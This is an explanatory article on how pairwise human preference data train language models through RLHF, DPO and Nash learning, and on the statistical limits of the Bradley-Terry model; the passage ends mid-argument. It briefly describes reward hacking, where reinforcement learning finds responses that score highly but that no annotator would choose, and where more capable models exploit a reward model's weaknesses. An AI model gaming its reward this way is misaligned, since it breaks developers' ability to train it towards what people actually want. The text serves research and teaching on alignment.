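# Pairwise preference data for aligning language models: what it leaves out, and richer forms of human feedback

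## How pairwise choices train a language model

Pairwise preference data record which of two responses to the same prompt a person preferred. Developers use them to train language models in qualities that no simple formula can score, such as the clarity of an explanation or the tact of a refusal. The best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), first trains a second model to predict people's choices, then trains the language model to write responses that the second model predicts people will prefer. A later method, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the language model directly on the choices.

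A prompt is the text a user sends to the model, and a response is the text the model returns. An annotator is a person, or sometimes another model, who judges responses to produce training data. In a pairwise comparison, the annotator sees two responses and records only which is better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on many models. A user asked who the president of South Africa is. One response was just the name Jacob Zuma. The other named Cyril Ramaphosa, warned that political positions change and suggested checking a recent source. The annotator preferred the second.

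The training record for that judgement contains the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected one, but not the annotator's reason for choosing. The annotator may have wanted the right name, liked the warning or favoured the fuller answer, and the record would be the same in each case.

Before using any comparisons, developers take a model that has learned to predict the next word in a large amount of text and train it further on example responses that people have written. This starting model usually produces the responses that annotators compare, and developers then train it on those comparisons.

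### From choices to scores

In RLHF the comparisons first train a reward model, which gives each response a single numerical score. Developers usually make one out of a language model, replacing the final layer, which predicts words, with one that outputs a number. No annotator ever supplies that number. The Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, links scores to choices:

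$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r(A) - r(B)), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here $r(A)$ and $r(B)$ are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the scores are equal, each response has a 50% chance of being chosen. If A scores 1 point more than B, annotators should choose A 73% of the time, and if it scores 2 points more, 88%. Elo ratings in chess work in much the same way, since the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

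To find the scores, training runs the formula backwards. For each record it computes the loss

$$-\log \sigma(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected}))$$

and adjusts the reward model to make the average loss smaller. The loss is large when the reward model gave the recorded choice a low probability.

| Score gap, chosen minus rejected | Predicted chance of the recorded choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|
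| −1 | 27% | 1.31 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 |

The loss never reaches zero, so a single record always pushes its two scores further apart. Records with the opposite choice limit this gap. If 100 annotators compared A and B and 73 chose A, the average loss would be lowest at a gap of about 1. In practice most pairs get one label, and the reward model has to infer the gap from choices between similar responses. A survey by Liu, Shi and Sun describes the simplest case, in which training changes only the last layer and the language model's internal representation of each response stays fixed. Reward modelling is then ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' features.

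The predicted probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. Adding 5 points to the score of every response to a prompt leaves each probability unchanged, so even unlimited comparisons could not determine the absolute level of the scores. Statisticians say that only the differences are identifiable. A score of 3.2 therefore can't be interpreted without knowing the scores of other responses to the same prompt.

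### From scores to a trained model

Next comes reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. The language model writes responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm, traditionally one called proximal policy optimization (PPO), makes the high-scoring responses more probable. The quantity to maximize is the score minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

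$$r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}$$

In this expression, $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the response, and $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model being trained gives to that response. The penalty is 2.3β for a response that has become ten times as probable as it was under the starting model. The average of the logarithm over the model's own responses is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

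The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates annotators' preferences. It was trained on responses roughly like those the starting model writes, and its scores become unreliable on text unlike them. Without some restraint, reinforcement learning tends to find responses that score very well but that no annotator would have chosen. The penalty also keeps the model from producing only a few high-scoring answers.

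RLHF therefore needs several models in memory and a good deal of sampling. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the separate reward model. They began from a known result: for any reward, the penalized objective has an exact best solution,

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The term $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Computing it would mean summing over every possible response, which is hopeless. But the equation also works in the other direction, and gives the reward in terms of the best model:

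$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. $Z(x)$ is the same for both responses, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that involves only the language model and its starting version:

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(\text{chosen})}{\pi_{\text{start}}(\text{chosen})} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(\text{rejected})}{\pi_{\text{start}}(\text{rejected})}\right)$$

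Suppose β is 0.1, and training has doubled the probability of the chosen response and halved that of the rejected one. The implied score gap is 0.1 × log 4, or about 0.14, which gives the chosen response a 53% chance of being preferred. For a gap of 1, the ratio between the two probabilities would have to change by a factor of about 22,000. Slight changes at each of several hundred words are enough to produce that shift, because the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of all its words.

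In experiments on models with up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO matched or beat RLHF with PPO at controlling sentiment, summarizing text and answering single questions. DPO simplifies training, but it learns from the same records under the same Bradley-Terry assumption, so anything the comparisons leave out is also missing from a DPO-trained model.

### Order, size and the other formats

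A pairwise comparison is ordinal feedback, which shows which response is better but not by how much. Cardinal feedback also measures the size of the difference, so one improvement can count as much as five others. If one response corrects a dangerous drug dose and five others each fix a misplaced comma, pairwise comparisons record all six improvements the same way, as wins.

The sizes of a reward model's scores come from how often annotators chose one kind of response over another, converted by a formula whose assumptions annotators do not always satisfy. Reinforcement learning nevertheless treats the scores as cardinal when it trades a gain on one prompt against a loss on another.

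Annotators can give feedback in other forms:

- Graded comparison: a choice with a level attached, such as "slightly better" or "much better".
- Ranking: an ordering of three or more responses to the same prompt.
- Rating: a score for one response on a fixed scale, such as 1 to 5.
- Thumbs up or down: a single positive or negative mark on one response.
- Attribute scores: separate scores for qualities such as accuracy and tone.
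- Span labels: marks on the particular words or passages that are good or bad.
- Critique: a written account of what is right or wrong with a response.
- Correction: an edited version of the response.
- Rubric: a written list of criteria, often weighted, against which a response is checked.

Most of these forms of feedback carry more information than a bare choice and cost more to collect. In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert reports that almost everyone still trains on comparisons reduced to "chosen" and "rejected", and keeps ratings separately.

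### The historical case for pairs

Training on pairwise choices predates chatbots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used it to train simulated robots and systems that played Atari video games. People watched two clips, each a second or two long, and picked the one that better fitted a short description of the task, taking three to five seconds on average. On eight simulated robotics tasks, training on 700 of these choices worked almost as well as training on the true reward, which the system could not access. About 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour, were enough to train a one-legged robot to do backflips, for which nobody had written a reward. The Atari results were less consistent, and in Qbert the system trained on human choices never got past the first level.

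Their main reason for asking for comparisons was that, while collecting feedback, they found people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent absolute scores. Lambert makes a similar but broader argument for preference data, that people can tell which of two answers is better long before they could write the better one. But that argument favours judging answers over writing them, so it would support ratings just as well as comparisons.

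Proponents add that people use number scales differently. One annotator gives a decent answer 4 out of 5, while another saves 4 for the exceptional. If each of them compares two responses instead, these habits drop out: shifting or stretching somebody's private scale leaves the order as it was. (Annotators' ratings and their choices can also conflict, which a difference in scale alone would not explain.)

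The last argument is that the labels fit a simple loss. Christiano and colleagues tested this by replacing the human with a program that knew the true reward, then comparing learning from its choices with learning from its exact scores. On the robotics tasks, learning from choices worked much better, probably because the rewards varied so much in size that the scores were hard to predict. On Atari, where the team had clipped the rewards to little more than their sign, neither method was consistently better. Since the program made no errors, the advantage on the robotics tasks came from the learning problem and not from human inconsistency. The test therefore does not measure how noisy human ratings would have been.

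OpenAI applied the method to general-purpose language models with InstructGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors and followed the sequence described above. They trained the starting model on example responses to about 13,000 prompts, trained the reward model on judgements for 33,000 prompts, and then used PPO to train the starting model against the reward model. The contractors ranked four to nine responses at a time, and the team split each ranking into pairs. Annotators preferred the responses of the largest InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, the model it came from, 85% of the time. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. These results convinced most developers that training on comparisons worked.

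The annotators did not always agree. Ouyang and colleagues report that pairs of annotators who produced the training data gave the same answer 72.6% of the time (±1.5 points), compared with the 50% expected from random choices. The rate was 77.3% in a separate group who had produced no training data. The team considered these rates quite high, and noted that researchers in an earlier project on summaries had agreed with one another 73% of the time.

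This 73% is how often two annotators agree, whereas the 73% that goes with a score gap of 1 is the chance that a single annotator chooses A. If every annotator had a 73% chance of choosing A, two of them would agree only 61% of the time, because both would have to pick A or both pick B. For two annotators to agree 73% of the time on pairs that were all equally hard, each would have to choose the favourite about 84% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of roughly 1.6. Real data mix pairs that have a clear favourite with near-ties, and the average agreement rate doesn't show how many there are of each.

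Most of InstructGPT's comparisons were each labelled by only one contractor to save money, so the data also did not distinguish contested choices from obvious ones. The reward models predicted the choices of annotators in their training data 72.4% of the time, and those of held-out annotators 69.6% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that comparisons were not necessarily the most efficient signal, and suggested having annotators edit responses or write critiques instead.

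### Pairwise data in 2026

Comparisons no longer dominate the later stages of training as they did in 2022. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) distinguishes RLHF from two newer kinds of reinforcement learning. One uses verifiable rewards, where a program checks a mathematical answer against the known solution or runs tests on code. The other uses rubrics, where a language model judges whether a response meets each criterion. Verifiable rewards need no annotator, but they cover only tasks whose results a program can check.

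NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a training recipe in which the primary stage of reinforcement learning uses verifiable rewards. A later, separate RLHF stage is meant to improve instruction-following, robustness and the general quality of interaction. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), which covers the model's larger successor, describes more than ten specialized models whose skills the final model learns. The chat model among them goes through several rounds of RLHF.

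The judge in those rounds is a generative reward model, a language model that reasons about two responses before it scores them. NVIDIA's team built a larger judge because they had noticed that more capable models exploited the reward model's weaknesses more during training. AI now does much of the annotator's work in this way, but it still compares responses in pairs. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), such a judge compares every pair among the responses sampled for a prompt, weighing the strengths and weaknesses of both before it gives each a helpfulness score and ranks them. The process still uses human choices, which come from the HelpSteer3 dataset and from votes on a public website where users compare chatbots. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) uses RLHF only for tasks that no program can check, and trains its pairwise judge on curated preference pairs with a log-sigmoid loss, much as InstructGPT's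 team trained their reward model.

Developers can also produce pairs without a judge. In Lambert's example, they prompt a model twice, once with an instruction to write in lowercase and once without it. They label the lowercase response as the chosen one and confirm the label with a few lines of code.

The Chinese developer DeepSeek has moved furthest from the 2022 recipe. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the company dropped conventional reward models. Rules and tests check whatever is easy to verify, and the language model itself judges the rest using rubrics. DeepSeek still collects human annotations for this, but says that a small and varied set is enough. It is hard to tell how common any of these arrangements is among the leading closed laboratories, because few developers publish their preference data or explain how they collected it.

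## What the Bradley-Terry model assumes

The Bradley-Terry formula rests on several assumptions about how annotators choose, and some can fail while others hold. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, derive it from a simple picture of one comparison. Each response has a fixed score, the same for everybody. An annotator who reads A and B perceives $r(A) + b(A)$ and $r(B) + b(B)$, where $b$ is that annotator's own bias towards each response, and picks the larger. The annotator therefore picks A whenever

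$$b(B) - b(A) < r(A) - r(B)$$

The only randomness is in who judges. Suppose that across the population, the difference between the two biases follows the standard logistic distribution, a bell curve with somewhat heavier tails than the normal distribution. Then the inequality holds with probability $\sigma(r(A) - r(B))$, which is the Bradley-Terry formula. The same formula results if one person's judgement varies in this way from one occasion to the next, so one cannot tell from a fitted gap whether annotators disagreed with each other or were individually inconsistent.

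The derivation contains four assumptions:

- One score: a single number describes each response to a prompt, whoever is judging.
- Only differences matter: the chance of choosing A depends on $r(A) - r(B)$ and nothing else about the pair, so the noise must have the same spread for every pair.
- Logistic noise: the spread has one particular shape.
- Consistent order: if most annotators prefer A to B and most prefer B to C, most prefer A to C. This follows from the first two assumptions, but it can also hold without them.

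Of the model's assumptions, the shape of the noise matters least. Replacing the logistic curve with a normal one gives the Thurstone model of 1927. After rescaling, the two models never differ by more than about one percentage point in the probability they give to a choice. Their relative difference is large only at the extremes. At a score gap of 6, the logistic curve gives the weaker response about 1 chance in 400, and the matching normal curve gives it about 1 in 4,700. A mislabelled record at that gap would have a loss of 6.0 under the logistic curve and 8.5 under the normal one, so the logistic version penalizes annotators' slips a little less.

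### More probabilities than scores

The second assumption is far more restrictive. The $n$ responses to a prompt form $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, and annotators could in principle have a separate preference probability for each pair. The Bradley-Terry model derives all these probabilities from $n$ scores, only $n-1$ of which are free, because the probabilities depend only on score differences. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, describe this as giving up expressive power to use fewer parameters.

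| Responses | Pairwise probabilities | Free scores | Probabilities the model cannot choose freely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 45 | 9 | 36 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 99 | 4,851 |

With three responses, any two of the pairwise preference probabilities determine the third, because score differences add and so odds multiply. If annotators prefer A to B by 3 to 1 (75%) and B to C by 3 to 1, the model must predict that they prefer A to C by 9 to 1 (90%).

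Real annotators could depart from this to varying degrees. If only 80% preferred A to C, no scores would reproduce the three probabilities exactly, but the preferences would still satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, which requires the chance of preferring A to C to be at least as large as the larger of the other two. At 60%, they would satisfy only weak stochastic transitivity, which requires A to beat C at least half the time. At 40%, the majority preferences would no longer give a consistent order, since a majority would prefer A to B, a majority B to C, and a majority C to A.

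Ordinary training data seldom allow anyone to check this. Sun and colleagues point out that each response usually appears in a single comparison, so $N$ responses come with $N/2$ comparisons, and no three responses are all compared with one another. The reward model has to infer the missing comparisons from similar responses. Sun and colleagues prove that if the assumptions hold and the true score varies smoothly with the language model's representation of a response, the estimated score differences approach the true ones as comparisons accumulate. InstructGPT's rankings did cover all three pairs among any three ranked responses. But a ranking cannot contain a cycle, so the pairs taken from one contractor's ranking are always consistent, even if that person would have chosen inconsistently when shown one pair at a time.

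### Near-copies in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two models' answers to the same prompt, allows a much better test. Its leaderboard gives each model one Bradley-Terry score, and many pairs of models have been compared hundreds or thousands of times. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) uses 1.8 million votes on 129 models to check whether the scores predict head-to-head results.

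For pairs of unrelated models, direct results closely matched the results implied by their records against shared opponents. The direct log-odds rose with the implied log-odds at a slope of 0.99, where the Bradley-Terry model predicts 1. The match was less close for related models. Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their 7,797 decisive votes, although their results against other models implied 60.3%.

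The team measured the effect by multiplying the score gap between two models by a factor that depended on how the models were related. The factor was 1.37 for versions of one model, 1.26 for different sizes from one generation, and 1.12 for other models from the same laboratory. A factor of 1.37 raises a predicted win rate of 70% to 76%. A smaller set of votes from a year later gave factors between 1.15 and 1.24.

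Choice theorists have expected something like this since 1960, when Gérard Debreu gave the example of two recordings of one piece of music. Most of what a listener likes or dislikes about the piece applies equally to both recordings, so it cancels out, and small differences in performance decide the choice. In the picture above, an annotator's biases towards two near-copies are almost the same, so the difference between those biases has a narrow spread and a small gap in quality decides more of the votes. The Arena data fit this account, since votes between two models were more decisive the more alike their answers were in wording. The data also fit another account, in which voters differ in tastes that affect how they judge whole families of models, and Bakshi and colleagues say the two accounts cannot be distinguished using the votes.

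All of this concerns scores for models, averaged over many prompts. A reward model scores single responses, and the team offers the extension to reward models only as a hypothesis. The hypothesis is plausible because preference datasets mix pairs sampled from one model, which are about as similar as two responses get, with pairs from different models. The same gap in score might then correspond to different probabilities in the two kinds of pair. The leaderboard was only modestly affected. A correction with four to six extra parameters roughly halved the error in the odds between related models and hardly changed the ranking.

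### What training recovers when the model is wrong

Training always produces scores, whether or not the assumptions hold. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, worked out what those scores mean by starting from the data. Let $P(x, A, B)$ be the frequency of records with prompt $x$ in which A is the chosen response and B the rejected one. What the data encode about a preference is the probability of each outcome given the pair:

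$$\omega(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{P(x, A, B)}{P(x, A, B) + P(x, B, A)}$$

The value of $\omega$ does not depend on how often the pair appears. If A won 30 times and B won 10 times, $\omega$ is 75%, and it would still be 75% if A had won 300 times and B 100 times.

The Bradley-Terry model can represent these probabilities exactly when the ratio of wins to losses splits into one factor for each response:

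$$\frac{P(x, A, B)}{P(x, B, A)} = \frac{h(x, A)}{h(x, B)}$$

where $h$ is always positive. The score is then the logarithm of $h$. The condition is necessary as well as sufficient, since under the Bradley-Terry model the odds of A over B are $e^{r(A)}/e^{r(B)}$, which already has this form.

Developers can sometimes make the condition true by design, by drawing the chosen response from one source and the rejected response, independently, from another. A record with A chosen and B rejected then has frequency proportional to $p_+(A)\,p_-(B)$, where $p_+$ and $p_-$ are the two sources' probabilities. The ratio splits as required, and the score of a response is $\log(p_+/p_-)$, which measures how much more typical it is of the source of chosen responses than of the source of rejected ones. Lambert's lowercase recipe, with its two separate prompts, has this structure. A dataset lacks it if someone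 made each chosen response by editing the rejected one, and Pukdee and colleagues warn that the model may be wrong for such pairs. Independence guarantees that scores exist but is not required, so the model can still hold for an edited dataset.

When no scores fit, the loss still has a definite minimum. Take one pair, and suppose annotators choose A with probability $\omega$ while the model predicts $q$. The average loss on that pair is

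$$-\omega \log q - (1-\omega)\log(1-q) = H(\omega) + D(\omega \,\|\, q)$$

The first term, the entropy of the annotators' choices, does not depend on the scores. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true and predicted probabilities, and it is zero only when they agree. Adding up over all pairs gives

$$\text{loss} = \text{constant} + \sum_{\text{pairs}} w(A,B)\; D\big(\omega(A \succ B)\,\|\,\sigma(r(A)-r(B))\big)$$

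where $w(A,B)$ is the share of comparisons that involved that pair. Training therefore finds the closest Bradley-Terry approximation, and a pair that annotators compared ten times as often counts ten times as much. If the model is correct, every divergence can reach zero together and the weights stop mattering, given enough data.

Pukdee and colleagues confirmed this on synthetic data. They built two sets of preferences, one that obeyed the Bradley-Terry model and one that did not, with the same closest Bradley-Terry approximation. With 131,072 comparisons, the learned scores were close to the same target in both cases. The average error in the predicted probabilities fell to 2.8 percentage points for the set that obeyed the model but was still 6.6 points for the other. More data would not remove most of that 6.6-point error.

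The choice of pairs also affects how fast a reward model learns. Pukdee and colleagues prove a bound on the error that shrinks when comparisons link the responses well, so that evidence about one carries over to others, and when the gaps between scores are large. They trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested all four on prompts from one of them, UltraFeedback. Training on UltraFeedback itself gave 82% accuracy. SHP, whose comparisons were the best linked to the test set, gave 78%. Two safety-focused datasets with poor links gave 74% and 75%, despite having larger score gaps than SHP. Another reward model supplied the test labels, so these figures measure agreement with that model rather than with human judges.

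### A cycle that no scores can represent

The most serious failure can occur with only three annotators, even if each is perfectly consistent. The first ranks three responses A, B, C, the second ranks them B, C, A, and the third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three annotators then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. This is called a Condorcet cycle.

Bradley-Terry scores cannot represent a cycle in which A is usually preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. The scores would have to satisfy $r(A) > r(B)$, $r(B) > r(C)$ and $r(C) > r(A)$, but the first two inequalities give $r(A) > r(C)$, which contradicts the third. Changing the noise distribution does not help, because the contradiction depends only on the order of the scores.

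Training returns an answer all the same. If annotators compare the three pairs equally often, the closest approximation gives every response the same score and predicts 50% throughout. The average loss is then 0.69, against 0.64 for the best possible predictions, so the training curve gives little sign of trouble. If they compare A with B ten times as often as either of the other pairs, the weights change the result:

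| Preference | Share of annotators | Prediction, equal numbers of comparisons | Prediction, ten times as many for A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 67% | 50% | 64% |
| B over C | 67% | 50% | 43% |
| C over A | 67% | 50% | 43% |

A now has the highest score and B the lowest, although nobody's opinion has changed. If the extra comparisons had been between B and C, B would have had the highest score. Which response the language model learns to produce therefore depends only on how many comparisons each pair receives.

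In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) require only that a reward model give the higher score to whichever response the majority prefers, with no requirement on the probabilities. If there are no ties, such scores exist exactly when the majority preferences contain no cycle. Any longer cycle also contains a cycle of three, so checking triples is enough to tell whether there is a cycle.

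They then proved that cycles become almost certain as the number of responses grows. With three or more annotators and $n$ responses, the probability of at least one cycle is at least $1 - c_1 e^{-c_2 n}$, for positive constants $c_1$ and $c_2$. In the simplest version, every annotator ranks the responses completely at random. In a second version, some responses can tend to rank higher than others. Each response has a positive weight, and an annotator picks the top response with probability proportional to its weight, then picks the next from those that remain in the same way, and so on. The weights must stay between two fixed limits however many responses there are.

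The result is less damaging than it sounds, because a cycle can be almost certain to exist even when few triples are cyclic. Three annotators can order three responses in 216 ways, and 12 of these produce a cycle. If rankings are random, 5.6% of triples are therefore cyclic on average, however many responses there are. Ten responses contain 120 triples, so about six or seven would be cyclic, and with hundreds of responses at least one cycle is almost certain. Liu and colleagues found a similar share, about 6%, when they simulated a whole population divided at random among the six possible orders.

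Under the ranking procedure in the version with weights, a random annotator prefers A to B with probability $\lambda_A/(\lambda_A + \lambda_B)$, where $\lambda$ is the weight. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with the logarithm of the weight as the score, so the population as a whole has no cycles unless weights are equal. The cycles in the theorem come from asking a fixed number of people about more and more responses of similar quality. If the panel grew instead, its majority preferences would come to follow the order of the weights. Real populations may have cyclic preferences for other reasons, as in the example with three annotators, but the theorem does not show that they do.

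### Looking for cycles in real votes

Psychologists have reported intransitive choices since Amos Tversky's 1969 experiments, but there is less evidence of them in votes on language models. In one Chatbot Arena dataset, *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) identifies three models, RWKV-4-Raven-14B, ChatGLM-6B and GPT4All-13B-snoozy, whose win rates violate even weak stochastic transitivity. One model in the dataset still beat all the others. A single cycle among many triples is weak evidence, because chance can easily push the win rate of a closely matched pair past 50%.

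*Ranking Unraveled* (2024) gives a more indirect measure. It examines triples of models in which the first usually beat the second and the second usually beat the third. A Bradley-Terry ranking kept that order in 77% of triples in an arena-style evaluation and 57% in a more controlled one. The failures could come from cycles, or from the ranking overturning a narrow majority to fit the other results. Bakshi and colleagues found that statistical models able to represent cycles predicted held-out Arena votes hardly any better than plain scores did, which is evidence against cycles playing a large role.

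Those figures all compare whole models. Averaging over thousands of prompts may hide cycles among individual responses, or create cycles that no single prompt contains. Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, notes that the usual tests assume a consistent order and look for violations, so finding none may only mean there was too little data. Toyoda's test assumes the opposite, so it can provide positive evidence of consistency. Using it on individual responses would take an unusual dataset. The simulations in the paper used 100 to 900 comparisons of every pair, whereas most preference datasets have one.

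Language models now do much of the judging, and they may also produce cycles. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) describes models that prefer A to B, B to C and C to A over repeated comparisons. It explains this as the Condorcet example within a single judge, where the model follows different consistent orderings on different occasions and pooling its answers produces the cycle.

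### Does training need more than the right order?

One reply to these problems is that reward models do not have to predict probabilities. In best-of-N sampling, a common use of reward models, the language model writes many responses and the system keeps the one with the highest score. Doubling or cubing every score would not change which response it keeps. Sun and colleagues therefore propose a weaker goal, order consistency, which means that the truly better of two responses should get the higher learned score. They assume only that annotators make fewer mistakes when the true difference is larger, which both the logistic and the normal curve satisfy.

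This goal allows a simpler method. The developer labels the chosen response in each pair 1 and the rejected one 0, then trains an ordinary classifier on the individual responses. The classifier estimates the probability that a response beats a random opponent, and the log-odds of that probability serve as the score.

Sun and colleagues compared the two approaches in more than 12,000 runs, with six language models and two datasets of prompts on helpfulness and harmlessness. An existing reward model labelled the training data and also measured the final quality, using the best of 500 responses. Overall, the classifiers gave larger improvements, and their performance fell less as label errors increased. The Bradley-Terry model did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. People disagree more often than that, so on this evidence classifiers are worth testing on human data.

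However, the simulation did not test what happens when the Bradley-Terry assumptions fail, because its annotator followed the Bradley-Terry model with an added scale factor. The annotator chose the better response with probability $\sigma(\beta \Delta r)$, where $\Delta r$ is the true gap between the responses and $\beta$ sets the annotator's skill. The classifiers outperformed the Bradley-Terry model even on data that fit its assumptions exactly, which suggests that their advantage comes from handling noise better.

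The theory has limits too. Sun and colleagues prove that a learned order that matches the labels will also match the true order, but their guarantee applies only when the learned order agrees with more than 85% of the labels. InstructGPT's reward models agreed with about 72%. Order is also enough for best-of-N sampling but not for reinforcement learning with a penalty, where the optimal policy multiplies each response's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, with β now the weight of the penalty. At β = 1, widening the score gap between two responses from 1 to 3 keeps their order the same but raises the ratio of their multipliers from 2.7 to 20. The theory also assumes that a true order exists, which is not the case when preferences form a cycle.

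The same argument led Sun and colleagues to question why annotators compare only responses to the same prompt. Two responses from one model to the same prompt are often about equally good, so their labels are unreliable. If the scores for each prompt follow a symmetric distribution with a single peak, two responses to different prompts differ more in score, on average, than two responses to the same prompt, and Sun and colleagues prove that a noisy annotator then labels more pairs correctly. Accuracy rises with the spread of the scores. If they are normally distributed, about 67% of labels are correct when $\beta$ times the standard deviation is 1, and about 78% when it is 2.

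In their experiments, reward models trained on comparisons across prompts did better than those trained on comparisons between responses to the same prompt. The advantage was largest when the same-prompt pairs were the two middling responses out of ten, and it mostly disappeared when they were the best and the worst. Randomly chosen pairs, which developers normally collect, had quality gaps about as small as those of the middling pairs.

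Comparing responses to different prompts could also determine how high the scores for one prompt should be relative to those for another, which same-prompt data leave open. But the annotator in these experiments was again a reward model, which can score any response. A person may not have a stable answer when asked whether a good recipe is better than a mediocre poem, and the experiments don't show how noisy such human labels would be.

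### Nash learning from human feedback

The other reply is to drop scores altogether. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) trains a preference model, which takes a prompt and two responses and estimates the probability that a random person prefers the first. Because the model takes both responses together, it can assign any probability to any pair, including probabilities that form cycles. In the ideal case, its estimates also don't depend on which pairs annotators compared, whereas the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores do. With limited data, it will still be less accurate on rare kinds of pairs.

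Without scores there is nothing to maximize in the usual sense, so Munos and colleagues set up a game. Each of two players chooses a policy, meaning a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. Both policies produce a response, and a player's payoff is the probability that people prefer that player's response. The aim is the policy whose worst result against any opponent is as good as possible:

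$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

The solution guarantees a win rate of at least 50%. No policy can guarantee more, because an opponent can always copy it and win half the time. When both players use the solution, neither can gain by switching, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium.

In the three-annotator cycle, a policy that always answers A wins only a third of the time against one that always answers C. Choosing A, B and C with equal probability, as in the solution to rock-paper-scissors, does better. Against a policy that always answers A, this mixture wins 50% of the time when it answers A, 33% when it answers B and 67% when it answers C, for an average of 50%. The same average holds against B and C, so no policy wins more than half the time against the mixture.

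Munos and colleagues argue that the Nash solution treats divided populations better. In their example, one group always prefers B to A, another always prefers A to C, a third always prefers C to B, and each group is indifferent between the other pairs. If the first group is slightly smaller than the other two, A gets the highest Bradley-Terry score, and a policy that only maximizes the score always answers A. If the first group is slightly larger, the policy always answers B. The Nash solution gives each response a probability close to one third, which shifts gradually as the group sizes change. The contrast is sharpest when there is no penalty for moving away from the starting model. With the penalty, RLHF also keeps responses with nearly equal scores close to their original proportions.

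The Nash solution does not protect minorities in general either. Liu and colleagues proved that, without ties, if one response beats every other by a majority, the solution always gives that response rather than a mix. This holds even when each majority is 51% and the remaining responses form a cycle among themselves.

Munos and colleagues developed an algorithm called Nash-MD to find the solution. The language model writes one response, and an opponent that blends the current model with the starting model writes another. The opponent's probabilities are proportional to $\pi^{1-\alpha}\pi_{\text{start}}^{\alpha}$, where α runs from 0 to 1. In place of a reward, training uses the preference model's estimated probability that the first response wins, minus one half, and it keeps the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. They proved that the policy converges to the equilibrium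 of the penalized game in a simplified version that stores a separate probability for every response.

Munos and colleagues tested Nash-MD on text summarization, with Google's PaLM 2 as the judge. When the model trained against a blend of itself and 12.5% starting model, its summaries won 60% of comparisons with those of an RLHF baseline. It won 49% when trained against an exact copy of itself, and 15% when trained only to beat the starting model. They did not claim that Nash-MD is better than RLHF, because the two methods used different learned models of preference, whose quality also affects the result.

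Whether the extra complexity is worthwhile depends on how inconsistent preferences are. Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, studied a version of the game whose payoff can be the log-odds of a preference. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, those log-odds are differences between scores, and the equilibrium is identical to the RLHF solution. If preferences depart only slightly from the model, the first step of a natural algorithm for the game nearly reproduces RLHF with each response's average advantage as its reward, and the second step adds most of the correction for cycles. Koriyama and Liang also question the game's goal, because preparing for the worst possible opponent is a pessimistic way to choose responses and a language model's users are not trying to beat it.

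## Why a choice does not show how strong a preference is

Suppose a developer must choose between two models that differ on three prompts. On a medical question, Model A gives sound advice and Model B makes a dangerous error. On the other two prompts, Model B's answers are slightly better written. Model B therefore wins two of the three pairwise comparisons. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, use this case to argue that developers collect the wrong kind of data. They value the medical correction at 100 and each improvement in style at 0.2, so Model A is far better even though it wins fewer comparisons.

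### Two people with the same data

Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method can always find the best available model if it learns only from ordinal comparisons. They start from a person's preferences between whole models and assume that these satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility theory, such as transitivity. The value of a model π is then a sum over prompts and responses:

$$V(\pi) = \sum_x \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x, y)$$

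Here $r(x, y)$ is cardinal, and it reflects both how good the response is and how much the prompt matters.

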